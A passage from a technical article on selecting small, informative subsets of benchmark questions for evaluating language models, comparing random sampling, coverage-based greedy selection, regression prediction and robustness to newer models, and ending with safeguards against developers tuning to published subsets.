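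In practice the loss is usually much smaller. On Smola's score matrices, the lowest average for facility location was 98.8% of the optimum, which would raise the bound in the example only from $0.05L$ to $0.06L$. An evaluator using the error bound should therefore calculate it from the value the selection actually reached.

One can also minimize the missing coverage, $n - f(S)$, directly. If dissimilarity behaves like a distance, so that a detour through a third question is never shorter than the direct route, this is the *k-median* problem. In 1999 Moses Charikar and colleagues published an algorithm that stays within 6⅔ times the minimum, and later algorithms have brought the factor below 3. In the example, a factor of 3 limits the error to $0.15L$. This guarantee applies to the missing coverage, which is what limits the error, but the limit still depends on $L$, which is unknown for a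 model that hasn't taken the test.

### What a random sample already provides

A plain average over random questions needs no similarities and no assumption about $L$. It is unbiased, which means that its errors average to zero over many draws. For a model with accuracy $p$ and a sample of $k$ questions from a large pool, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{k}}$$

With an accuracy of 0.8 and 100 randomly drawn questions, the standard error is 0.04. About 95% of such samples give a score within 8 points of the true one, and the average error is about 3.2 points. Quadrupling the number of questions halves all three figures. No such rule links error to the number of questions in a coverage selection, and the error of Yao and colleagues' overall score was no lower with 200 questions than with 80.

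Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise than their separate standard errors suggest, because questions that both answer correctly or both miss don't affect the difference. Suppose the models have accuracies of 80% and 78%, where the better model alone answers 6% of the questions correctly and the worse model alone answers 4%. The difference between their scores on 100 random questions then has a standard error of 3.2 points. About one in five such samples ranks the models in the wrong order, and about one in ten produces a tie.

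An evaluator can also combine random sampling with coverage by grouping similar questions, drawing one at random from each group and weighting it by the group's size. The estimate is unbiased even if the groups are poor. In the opening example, X, whose full score is 70%, would have a 7/8 chance of scoring 80% and a 1/8 chance of scoring 0%, which averages to 70%. If the groups are good, the estimate is also more precise than one from a plain random sample of the same size.

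### Regression on random questions

When results from earlier models are available, an evaluator can learn to predict a new model's full score from its answers to a few questions. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tests whether those questions need to be carefully chosen. It compares 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, law, medicine and image recognition, with 83 to 448 models per benchmark.

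In each of 100 trials, a random three quarters of the models were *source models*, whose results on every question the methods could use. The rest were *target models*. Each method estimated a target model's full score from that model's results on only 50 questions.

The method closest to weighted coverage picks representatives by k-medoids clustering, using past results as the measure of similarity, and weights them by the number of questions they represent. Another method draws random questions and applies *ridge regression*, which predicts the full score as a weighted sum of the answers. It chooses the weights $w$ to minimize

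$$\sum_{m} \big(\bar{y}_m - w_0 - w \cdot x_m\big)^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2$$

where $x_m$ lists source model $m$'s results on the selected questions and $\bar{y}_m$ is its full score. The last term keeps the weights small, so that the formula doesn't fit accidents in the data. The following errors are in percentage points, averaged over the benchmarks:

| Questions and prediction | 50 questions | 100 questions | 200 questions |
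|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random, plain average | 4.8 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Representative, weighted average | 4.9 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Representative, item response model | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Random, ridge regression | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets, ridge regression | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Weighted representatives did slightly worse than a plain random average with 50 questions, and much worse with 200. They do better only with a better prediction step, such as an item response model, which estimates a difficulty for every question and an ability for every model. But ridge regression on random questions does about as well. Ridge regression reduced the error by 37% on average compared with the plain random average, and choosing the best of 10,000 random sets increased the reduction only to 42%.

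Zhang and colleagues also state that the plain random average beats every other method with twice as many questions. Their own averages contradict this. Ridge regression on 50 random questions was off by 2.9 points, while a plain average of 100 was off by 3.3. Learned prediction can have a considerably larger advantage on a particular benchmark. According to *tinyBenchmarks* (2024), random sampling on MMLU would need more than 400 questions to match its item response method with 100.

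### Questions chosen to be good predictors

Selection can still help if it aims directly at prediction. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, use a greedy method called *minimum redundancy maximum relevance*, or mRMR. It starts with the question whose results carry the most information about the full score. After that, each pick maximizes

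$$\frac{I(i; \bar{y})}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S} I(i; j)}$$

where $I$ is mutual information across the source models. The numerator rewards questions that predict the full score, and the denominator penalizes overlap with the questions already selected.

The 1978 theorem doesn't apply here, despite the similarity to coverage selection. An objective's marginal gains add up to the same total for a set of questions regardless of the order in which they were picked, but the sum of these quotients generally depends on the order.

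For the prediction step, Bowyer and colleagues use ridge regression or *kernel* ridge regression, which also considers pairs of questions. A model that answers both of two questions correctly may deserve more credit than the two separate weights would give it. This table shows the results on seven benchmarks with 30 source models and a tenth of the questions, with errors again in percentage points:

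| Questions and prediction | Error | Kendall's tau |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random, plain average | 2.80 | 0.770 |
| Representative, weighted average | 3.77 | 0.744 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets, ridge | 1.93 | 0.776 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets, kernel ridge | 1.86 | 0.800 |
| mRMR, ridge | 1.79 | 0.823 |
| mRMR, kernel ridge | 1.54 | 0.835 |

About three quarters of the reduction in error, from 2.80 to 1.86, comes from applying kernel ridge regression to the best random set. Replacing that set with mRMR's questions provides the rest. For rankings, mRMR contributes slightly more than half of the improvement.

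Choosing representative questions can also work well. When Bowyer and colleagues had very few source models, mRMR couldn't reliably identify informative questions, and the item response method, which spreads its questions over the benchmark, had lower errors than mRMR. On four Python programming benchmarks, they chose questions using single-attempt success rates and then predicted success rates for up to 64 attempts. When they kept at least a tenth of the questions, clustering produced the best subsets, once ridge regression had replaced the weighted average.

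### Questions on which models disagree

Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, drop coverage altogether. They rate each question separately by how much the source models disagree on it, and keep the highest-rated. If $p_m(c)$ is the probability that model $m$ gives to answer option $c$, the rating is essentially

$$\sum_{c} \max_m\, p_m(c)$$

The rating is 1 if all models are certain of the same answer, and 2 if they are certain but split between two answers. The printed formula also divides by the number of options, which doesn't affect the order when every question has the same number.

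Under simplifying assumptions, Rubinstein and colleagues prove that disagreement identifies the most informative question for telling models apart. The measure of disagreement in their proof is closely related to the rating above. But the proof applies to one question at a time, so two copies of the most informative question would both be at the top of the list, like G and G′ in the four-question example.

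Ignoring duplicates did little harm in their experiments, which used 424 language models. They selected the questions and trained the predictor on models published before January 13, 2024, and tested on later ones. The predictor is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It receives the model's probabilities for all answer options, so it has more information than right and wrong answers alone. Each cell of the next table gives the error in percentage points for 100 questions, followed by Spearman's rank correlation:

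| Benchmark | Random, plain average | Random, forest | Disagreement, forest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MMLU | 3.45 (0.916) | 1.81 (0.933) | 1.07 (0.987) |
| HellaSwag | 2.85 (0.839) | 1.36 (0.938) | 1.01 (0.984) |
| Winogrande | 3.60 (0.827) | 1.29 (0.926) | 1.00 (0.967) |
| ARC | 2.61 (0.898) | 1.72 (0.938) | 1.47 (0.971) |

The prediction step produced between 69% and 89% of the reduction in error. Selection mattered more for rankings, and on MMLU it accounted for about three quarters of the improvement. Selection still needed the prediction step, because a plain average over the most contested questions would measure performance only on those questions. Requiring equal numbers of questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, a simple form of coverage, lowered the rank correlation from 0.987 to 0.978.

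The method needs many source models. With 30, its rank correlation on MMLU was 0.844, worse than the 0.916 from a plain average on randomly chosen questions, which needs no source models. Running 385 source models on MMLU takes about 3,284 GPU-hours, and each later evaluation saves about 8.5 GPU-hours, so the method saves computation overall only after 389 evaluations. That number is realistic for a developer who tests hundreds of versions during training, and downloading existing results can avoid most of the initial computation. The method also requires fixed answer options, which excludes most tests of writing and of agents.

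### When new models are stronger than the old ones

All of these gains depend on new models behaving like the source models. Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment with the weakest half of the models as sources and the strongest 30% as targets, and Bowyer and colleagues later did the same. The table combines their results:

| Questions and prediction | Zhang: error, 50 questions | Zhang: error, 200 questions | Bowyer: error, 10% of questions | Bowyer: tau |
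|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random, plain average | 4.6 | 2.0 | 3.12 | 0.758 |
| Representative, weighted average | 5.6 | 3.4 | 9.04 | 0.687 |
| Representative, item response model | 4.7 | 2.5 | 3.67 | 0.731 |
| Random, ridge | 13.6 | 11.1 | – | – |
| Best of 10,000 random sets, ridge | 12.8 | 11.1 | 10.46 | 0.462 |
| mRMR, kernel ridge | – | – | 10.54 | 0.511 |
| Random, corrected average | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.89 | 0.767 |

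The methods that worked best on familiar models became the worst on unfamiliar ones. With mRMR and kernel ridge regression, about 24% of model pairs were in the wrong order, compared with 8% for familiar models. Adding questions barely helped ridge regression, which suggests a systematic error. A regression fitted only to weak models tends to pull its estimates toward their scores.

The choice of questions can make this worse. A question that every source model fails has no mutual information with their scores, so mRMR doesn't favor it, even though it may separate stronger models. Selection by text similarity avoids this problem because it doesn't use past results.

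A model's strength seems to matter more than its unfamiliarity. When Bowyer and colleagues instead held out a whole family of models, such as Qwen or Llama, the error of mRMR with kernel ridge regression stayed at about 1.5 points.

Only the corrected average in the last row did better than plain random sampling in both experiments. Zhang and colleagues adapted it from a statistical method called augmented inverse propensity weighting. It uses the old models only to judge whether the random sample was unusually easy or hard:

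1. Test the new model on $k$ random questions.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the new model's result on a question from the source models' results on the same question.
3. Use it to predict the new model's average on the sampled questions, $\hat{g}_S$, and on all the others, $\hat{g}_{\text{rest}}$.
4. Correct the observed average $\bar{y}_S$ by the difference:

$$\hat{y} = \bar{y}_S + \left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)\big(\hat{g}_{\text{rest}} - \hat{g}_S\big)$$

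Suppose a model scores 80% on a small sample from a large benchmark. If the regression predicts 70% on the sampled questions and 65% on the rest, the sample was probably too easy, and the estimate falls to about 75%. Even if all the predictions are 20 points too low, the 5-point difference between them is unchanged. With 50 questions, the correction beat the plain average on 18 of 19 benchmarks for stronger models, but it reduced the error by only 13% on average. With 200 questions, it reduced the error by 2%.

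Rubinstein and colleagues also tested stronger models. In their hardest split, the weakest target model scored 8.18 points above the strongest source model. The rank correlation was 0.892, compared with 0.874 for a plain random average, so most of the advantage disappeared. They report no score errors for this split, but a standard random forest averages the scores it was trained on, so it can't predict a score above the highest of them. Every estimate from such a forest would therefore have been at least 8.18 points too low.

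They consider a gap of this size unrealistic, because new models usually overlap with old ones in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues argue that this case is the more relevant one, because the purpose of benchmarking is to find better models. Each view fits some evaluators, since most versions that a developer tests during training are no better than existing models, whereas a new flagship model may well be better than all of them. For such a model, a random sample of questions is a useful check on the predicted score. With 100 questions and an accuracy of around 80%, an 8-point error in the predicted score is two standard errors, large enough to notice in about half of all random samples.

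## Whether a selection holds for other models and other behaviours

New models can cause problems for coverage as well as for prediction. With neuron coverage, the coverage function comes from one indicator model, and the $1 - 1/e$ theorem applies only to that function. The evaluator then gives the selected questions to models with different neurons, in which the questions may overlap differently.

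### How much coverage carries over to a second model

Let $f(S)$ be the share of the first model's elements that a selection $S$ covers, and $g(S)$ the share of the second model's. Suppose $f$ and $g$ never differ by more than $d$ on any set of $k$ items. Greedy selection on the first model returns $S$. Let $O$ be the best set of $k$ items for the second model, so that $g(O) = \text{OPT}$.

1. The set $O$ also does fairly well on the first model, because $f(O) \geq \text{OPT} - d$.
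2. The first model's own optimum is at least $f(O)$, so the theorem gives $f(S) \geq (1 - 1/e)(\text{OPT} - d)$.
3. Going back to the second model costs at most another $d$. Hence

$$g(S) \;\geq\; \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{e}\right)\text{OPT} - \left(2 - \tfrac{1}{e}\right) d$$

With OPT = 0.8 and $d$ = 0.1, the selection covers at least 0.34 of the second model's elements. The bound would be 0.51 if the two models agreed perfectly, and it guarantees nothing once $d$ exceeds 0.31. An evaluator who knows $f(S)$ can usually get a stronger bound by subtracting $d$ from it. For example, with $d$ = 0.1, a selection that covers 0.75 of the first model's elements covers at least 0.65 of the second's.

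The hard part is finding $d$, because two models can agree on individual questions and still differ on sets of them. Suppose two questions each cover half of the elements in both models, but the halves don't overlap in the first model and are identical in the second. The pair then covers every element in the first model and only half in the second. EffiEval's cutoff gives most questions a similar number of neurons in any given model, so those numbers are of very little use for finding $d$. To check $d$, an evaluator would need the second model's coverage for every question in the pool, and could then run greedy selection on that model instead.

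Without such closeness, a selection made on one model has no guarantee on another. If half the questions in a pool cover only the first model's elements and the other half only the second's, a selection made on the first model may cover nothing in the second. Real models are surely closer than that, but EffiEval's MMLU selections ranked models less accurately than random questions did when a Qwen model was the indicator.

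Similarities between texts avoid the problem because the coverage value is the same for every model. The unknown constant $L$ in the error bound describes how closely a model's scores follow the similarities, and this can still vary between models.

### Covering several models at once

An evaluator with several indicator models can add their coverage functions together. The sum is also a weighted coverage function, over a universe that contains each model's elements separately, so greedy selection keeps the $1 - 1/e$ guarantee. The transfer bound also applies to the average, with $d$ measuring how far a new model is from the average of the old ones.

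However, average coverage can be high even when one model is badly covered. Suppose there are two models and the budget is one question. Question P covers 90% of the first model's elements and none of the second's, while question Q covers 40% of each model's. Greedy selection picks P because its average coverage is 45%, compared with 40% for Q.

The obvious alternative is to maximize the coverage of the worst-covered model, but this objective isn't submodular. Suppose one question covers everything in the first model and nothing in the second, and another question does the reverse. Either question alone leaves the minimum coverage at 0, and together they raise it to 1. The second question's gain therefore grows from 0 to 1 once the first is selected.

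Krause, McMahan and colleagues add two questions to this example in *Selecting Observations against Adversarial Objectives* to show how badly greedy selection can fail. If each new question covers a different 1% of each model's elements, greedy selection with a budget of two picks both, because only they raise the minimum coverage right away. It ends at 2%, whereas the two specialized questions would have reached 100%.

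Their algorithm for such problems is called SATURATE, and they published a fuller account of it in 2008 as *Robust Submodular Observation Selection*. It works backwards from a target:

1. Guess a coverage level $c$ that every model should reach.
2. Cap each model's coverage at $c$, so that a model gets no credit for anything above it, and average the capped values. The average is still monotone and submodular, and it equals $c$ only when every model has reached $c$.
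3. Run greedy selection on this average until it reaches $c$.
4. If that takes too many questions, lower $c$. Otherwise raise it, and repeat until the guesses converge.

In the example, a target of 100% makes each specialized question worth 0.5 at the first step and each 1% question worth 0.01, so greedy selection picks the right pair.

The guarantee is that the worst-covered model does at least as well as under the best possible selection of $k$ questions. In exchange, SATURATE may use up to $\alpha k$ questions. If coverage counts elements, then

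$$\alpha = 1 + \ln\Big(\max_{i} \sum_{m} f_m(\{i\})\Big)$$

where $f_m$ is the coverage function of model $m$. With three indicator models and at most 448 neurons per question in each, $\alpha$ is about 8.2, so a budget of 100 could grow to 820 questions. That is a lot to pay for a guarantee. Krause and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 in their own experiments, which keeps to the budget but gives up the guarantee, and still got good results. When they chose where to measure rainfall among 167 locations, SATURATE did far better than greedy selection at the worst-predicted location. Its average error was also comparable to that of a selection made for the average.

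Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always stay within the budget and guarantee a positive share of the optimal worst-case coverage. Suppose each element is treated as a separate "model". The worst-covered model then has a coverage of 1 if the selection covers every element, and 0 otherwise. Whenever $k$ items are enough for a full cover, the algorithm would therefore have to find one, which would solve set cover, an NP-hard problem.

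This argument needs as many models as elements, and an evaluator may have only three models. In 2010 Chandra Chekuri, Jan Vondrák and Rico Zenklusen showed that for a fixed number of objectives, a polynomial-time algorithm can come arbitrarily close to $1 - 1/e$ for all of them within the budget. Their algorithm is much more complicated than greedy selection.

### Tests on models released later

The bounds don't show how different next year's models will be, so the only real test is to select on old models and wait for new ones. Smola imitated this with past data by repeating the prediction test on three collections, training on older models and holding out newer ones. The table shows the share of variance explained with five benchmarks. The last column is a control that uses facility location on random splits of the same sizes instead of splits by date.

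| Collection | Old models | New models | Facility location | Explained variance | Mutual information | Random | Facility location, random splits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HELM Lite | 30 | 61 | 0.718 | 0.581 | 0.509 | 0.382 | 0.694 |
| MTEB | 263 | 57 | 0.734 | 0.727 | 0.457 | 0.647 | 0.784 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard v2 | 2,593 | 1,888 | 0.736 | 0.723 | 0.706 | 0.655 | 0.698 |

Facility location did about as well on later models as on random ones, and beat random selection on all three collections. But part of this success comes from measuring variance around the old models' average. If the new models are better across the board, any selection that detects the improvement explains much of that variance. Measured against the new models' own average, facility location explained only 0.371 of the variance on HELM Lite, 0.311 less than in the control. The other methods lost a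 similar amount, so the newer models were harder to predict whichever benchmarks the evaluator ran.

In a fourth collection, from the research group Epoch AI, the ranking of the methods changed with the cutoff date. With a July 2024 cutoff, facility location explained 0.882 of the variance and the explained-variance method explained 0.286. With a January 2026 cutoff, the figures were 0.441 and 0.719. With a January 2025 cutoff, no method did better than guessing the new models' own average. Each result comes from a single split, and Smola leaves open how fast a selection becomes outdated. In Wang's chronological test, the greedy set ranked the latest models no better than random sets did.

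On MTEB, facility location's explained variance fell from 0.767 to 0.621 when the whole family of related models being predicted was left out of the training data. The selection hardly changed, which suggests that the benchmarks were well chosen and that the drop came from differences between families in how benchmark scores relate to each other. However, a stable selection isn't necessarily the best one for the missing family. Explained variance also differed widely between families, at 0.868 for models from the developer Minish Lab and 0.318 for those from Jina AI.

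### Selecting with few earlier models, or none

New benchmarks have no long history of results to learn from. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning More from Less*, get by with ten earlier models, by using what happens inside them as well as their answers. Their method, RepCore, has four steps:

1. The ten models answer every question, and the evaluator stores each model's internal state at the last token of each answer.
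2. A small network translates these states into a common format of 32 numbers. It learns to do so by predicting whether the answer was correct.
3. The evaluator averages the 32 numbers over the ten models, clusters the questions, and selects the question nearest to the center of each cluster.
4. A new model answers only the selected questions. A regression then predicts its other results from the share of the ten models that answered each question correctly.

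This uses more of the internal state than neuron coverage does, but the selection comes from clustering, so the 63% guarantee plays no part. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tested EffiEval, which gives an outside check on neuron coverage. These are averages over five benchmarks and subsets of 10 to 50 questions, with errors in percentage points:

| Method | Spearman's rho | Error |
|---|---:|---:|
| RepCore | 0.842 | 5.4 |
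| Random | 0.818 | 7.0 |
| Item response model | 0.811 | 5.7 |
| EffiEval | 0.762 | 11.1 |

EffiEval did clearly worse than random selection here, though its results varied a lot by benchmark. Its rho was 0.849 on ARC, slightly above RepCore's 0.844, but only 0.628 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of very different reasoning tasks. The subsets were also smaller than those in EffiEval's own tests.

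RepCore's advantage in ranking shrank on later models. When the ten source models came from the 30 oldest and the rest served as targets, its rho with 30 questions was 0.853, compared with 0.845 for random questions. Its score error was still lower, at 5.0 points against 6.0. The choice of source models had a much larger effect on rho. With 30 questions, ten varied models gave a rho of 0.868, ten strong ones gave 0.778, and a pool restricted to the Llama and InternVL families gave 0.686. An evaluator limited to those two families would have done better to draw questions at random. Closed models can't serve as full sources because the method needs their internal states, but they can still be targets.

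Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Scales++*, need no earlier models. They ask GPT-4o to rate how much each question demands of 16 abilities and areas of knowledge, such as logical reasoning or social science, on a scale from 0 to 5. Clustering on these ratings supplies the questions. The score estimate combines a weighted average over the clusters with a prediction from the ratings. They tested it on the 95 most recent of 395 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, with these errors in percentage points:

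| Share of the 28,659 questions | Random | Item response model | Scales++ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.25% | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.5% | 2.7 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 1% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 2% | 1.4 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

The item response model learned from 300 older models but did worse than random selection at three of the four sizes. Scales++ was one point better than random selection with about 71 questions and about equal to it with about 142 or more.

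A better test of the idea is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions that GPT-4o mostly can't answer. On six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, Scales++ had an error of 3.5 points with 1% of the questions, compared with 5.3 for random selection. With 2%, the errors were 2.9 and 3.2. So a model can apparently rate what a question demands without being able to answer it. Bean and colleagues also published ready-made subsets, but they chose the ones that had predicted these six models best, so the subsets may do less well on others.

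Ratings like these could also define a universe for greedy selection, though nobody seems to have tried this. Each ability at each level would be an element, and "logical reasoning at level 4" would mean the same thing for every model tested.

### Behaviors missing from the universe

Coverage counts only the elements that someone has listed. A behavior that no question in the pool elicits stays uncovered, and the coverage value does not show that it is missing. For example, a selection that covers every neuron MMLU activates in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still leaves the other 82% of the model's neurons uncovered.

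A selection can also drop behaviors that the pool does test, if the universe doesn't include them. Smola measured how much this matters by leaving out one group of related benchmarks at a time, such as one type of MTEB task. A "blind" selection never saw the group. An "aware" selection couldn't pick from the group either, but it counted the group's benchmarks among those to be predicted, using older models' scores on them. With five benchmarks, facility location explained this much of the variance in the missing group:

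| Collection | Random | Blind | Aware |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MMLU | 0.886 | 0.901 | 0.902 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard v1 | 0.805 | 0.830 | 0.839 |
| HELM MMLU | 0.717 | 0.741 | 0.747 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard v2 | 0.535 | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| MTEB | 0.676 | 0.668 | 0.707 |
| Nine leaderboards | 0.283 | 0.284 | 0.367 |

On MTEB and the nine leaderboards, the blind selection was no better than random. It was significantly better only in the first two rows, where one general ability accounts for most of the scores and almost any benchmark predicts the others. Adding the group to the list of targets helped significantly on MTEB and on the second Open LLM Leaderboard, without running any benchmark from the group. But this requires some earlier models' scores on the new tests.

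Blind selection is poorly suited to dangerous behaviors, because there is little reason to expect general ability to predict whether a model will, for example, help with a cyberattack or deceive its user. Someone has to think of the behavior, write questions that could elicit it, and add it to the list of elements to cover.

A selection may also miss important questions if the indicator model is weak. When the model lacks a capability, a question that tests it may activate the same neurons as any other question the model fails to understand. Greedy selection would then gain no new coverage by including the question, even though it might reveal something important about a stronger model.

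Even a listed behavior can slip through, because coverage counts it in full after one question. If a question triggers some behavior in 1% of attempts, a single attempt will miss it 99 times out of 100. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 300 attempts. Repeating the question is one answer. Another is to give each element credit for up to $r$ questions instead of one:

$$f_r(S) = \sum_{u \in U} \min\big(r,\ \text{number of questions in } S \text{ that cover } u\big)$$

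A question adds 1 only for each of its elements that fewer than $r$ selected questions already cover. Its gain therefore never grows as more questions are selected, so the $1 - 1/e$ bound still holds. The evaluator can set a higher $r$, or a higher weight, for the behaviours that matter most.

### Tuning to a published subset

A selection can also fail because developers know about it. Smola warns that a small set of benchmarks invites overfitting, where models improve on the selected tests but not in general. This is tempting because training on a few questions can raise the score on a small subset a lot. Suppose a model answers 70% of MMLU correctly, and its developer trains it on 100 published questions until it gets them all right. Its score on those questions rises by about 30 points. If it learns nothing else, its score on all 14,042 questions rises by about 0.2 points.

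Keeping the list of selected questions secret may not be enough, because anyone with the same pool, indicator model and settings can reproduce a plain greedy selection, apart from ties. Stochastic greedy is safer if the evaluator keeps the random seed private until the tests are over.

Coverage objectives give some protection against leaks that happen before the selection, but none against leaks after the list is fixed. Smola simulated an early leak by raising the scores of a random 30% of models on a single benchmark by a fifth of its range. Selection with either facility location or explained variance never included that benchmark in the first five, because its scores no longer matched those of the other benchmarks well.

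Smola suggests two precautions, mandatory benchmarks and periodic full evaluations. With mandatory items, the selection starts from the mandatory set $M$ instead of the empty set, and greedy selection fills the remaining places. By the theorem, the greedy choices add at least $1 - 1/e$ of the most that any choice of items for those places could add to $f(M)$. Making a question about a dangerous behavior mandatory keeps it in the test even if it adds little coverage. But this doesn't protect against tuning, since developers can predict the mandatory items most easily.

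Rotation helps with that. The evaluator retires the selected questions after each round and runs greedy selection on the rest. The guarantee then applies relative to the smaller pool. In the four-question example, using A and B in the first round leaves only G and G′ for the next, and coverage drops from ten behaviors to six. Rotation reduces coverage of rare behaviors most, because a behavior with a single question can appear in only one round unless someone writes new questions for it. Scores from different rounds are also hard to compare, so the evaluator should run at least one unchanged model on the questions from both rounds.

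Full runs catch both tuning and staleness, but even infrequent ones soon account for most of the compute. If a subset takes 1% of the compute of the full benchmark and every tenth version of a model gets a full run, the total is about 11% of the compute needed to run the full benchmark on every version. Between full runs, 100 random questions from the rest of the pool provide a quick check. At an accuracy of 70%, their score has a standard error of 4.6 points, so the check can expose a 30-point jump on the published questions but not a 5-point one.
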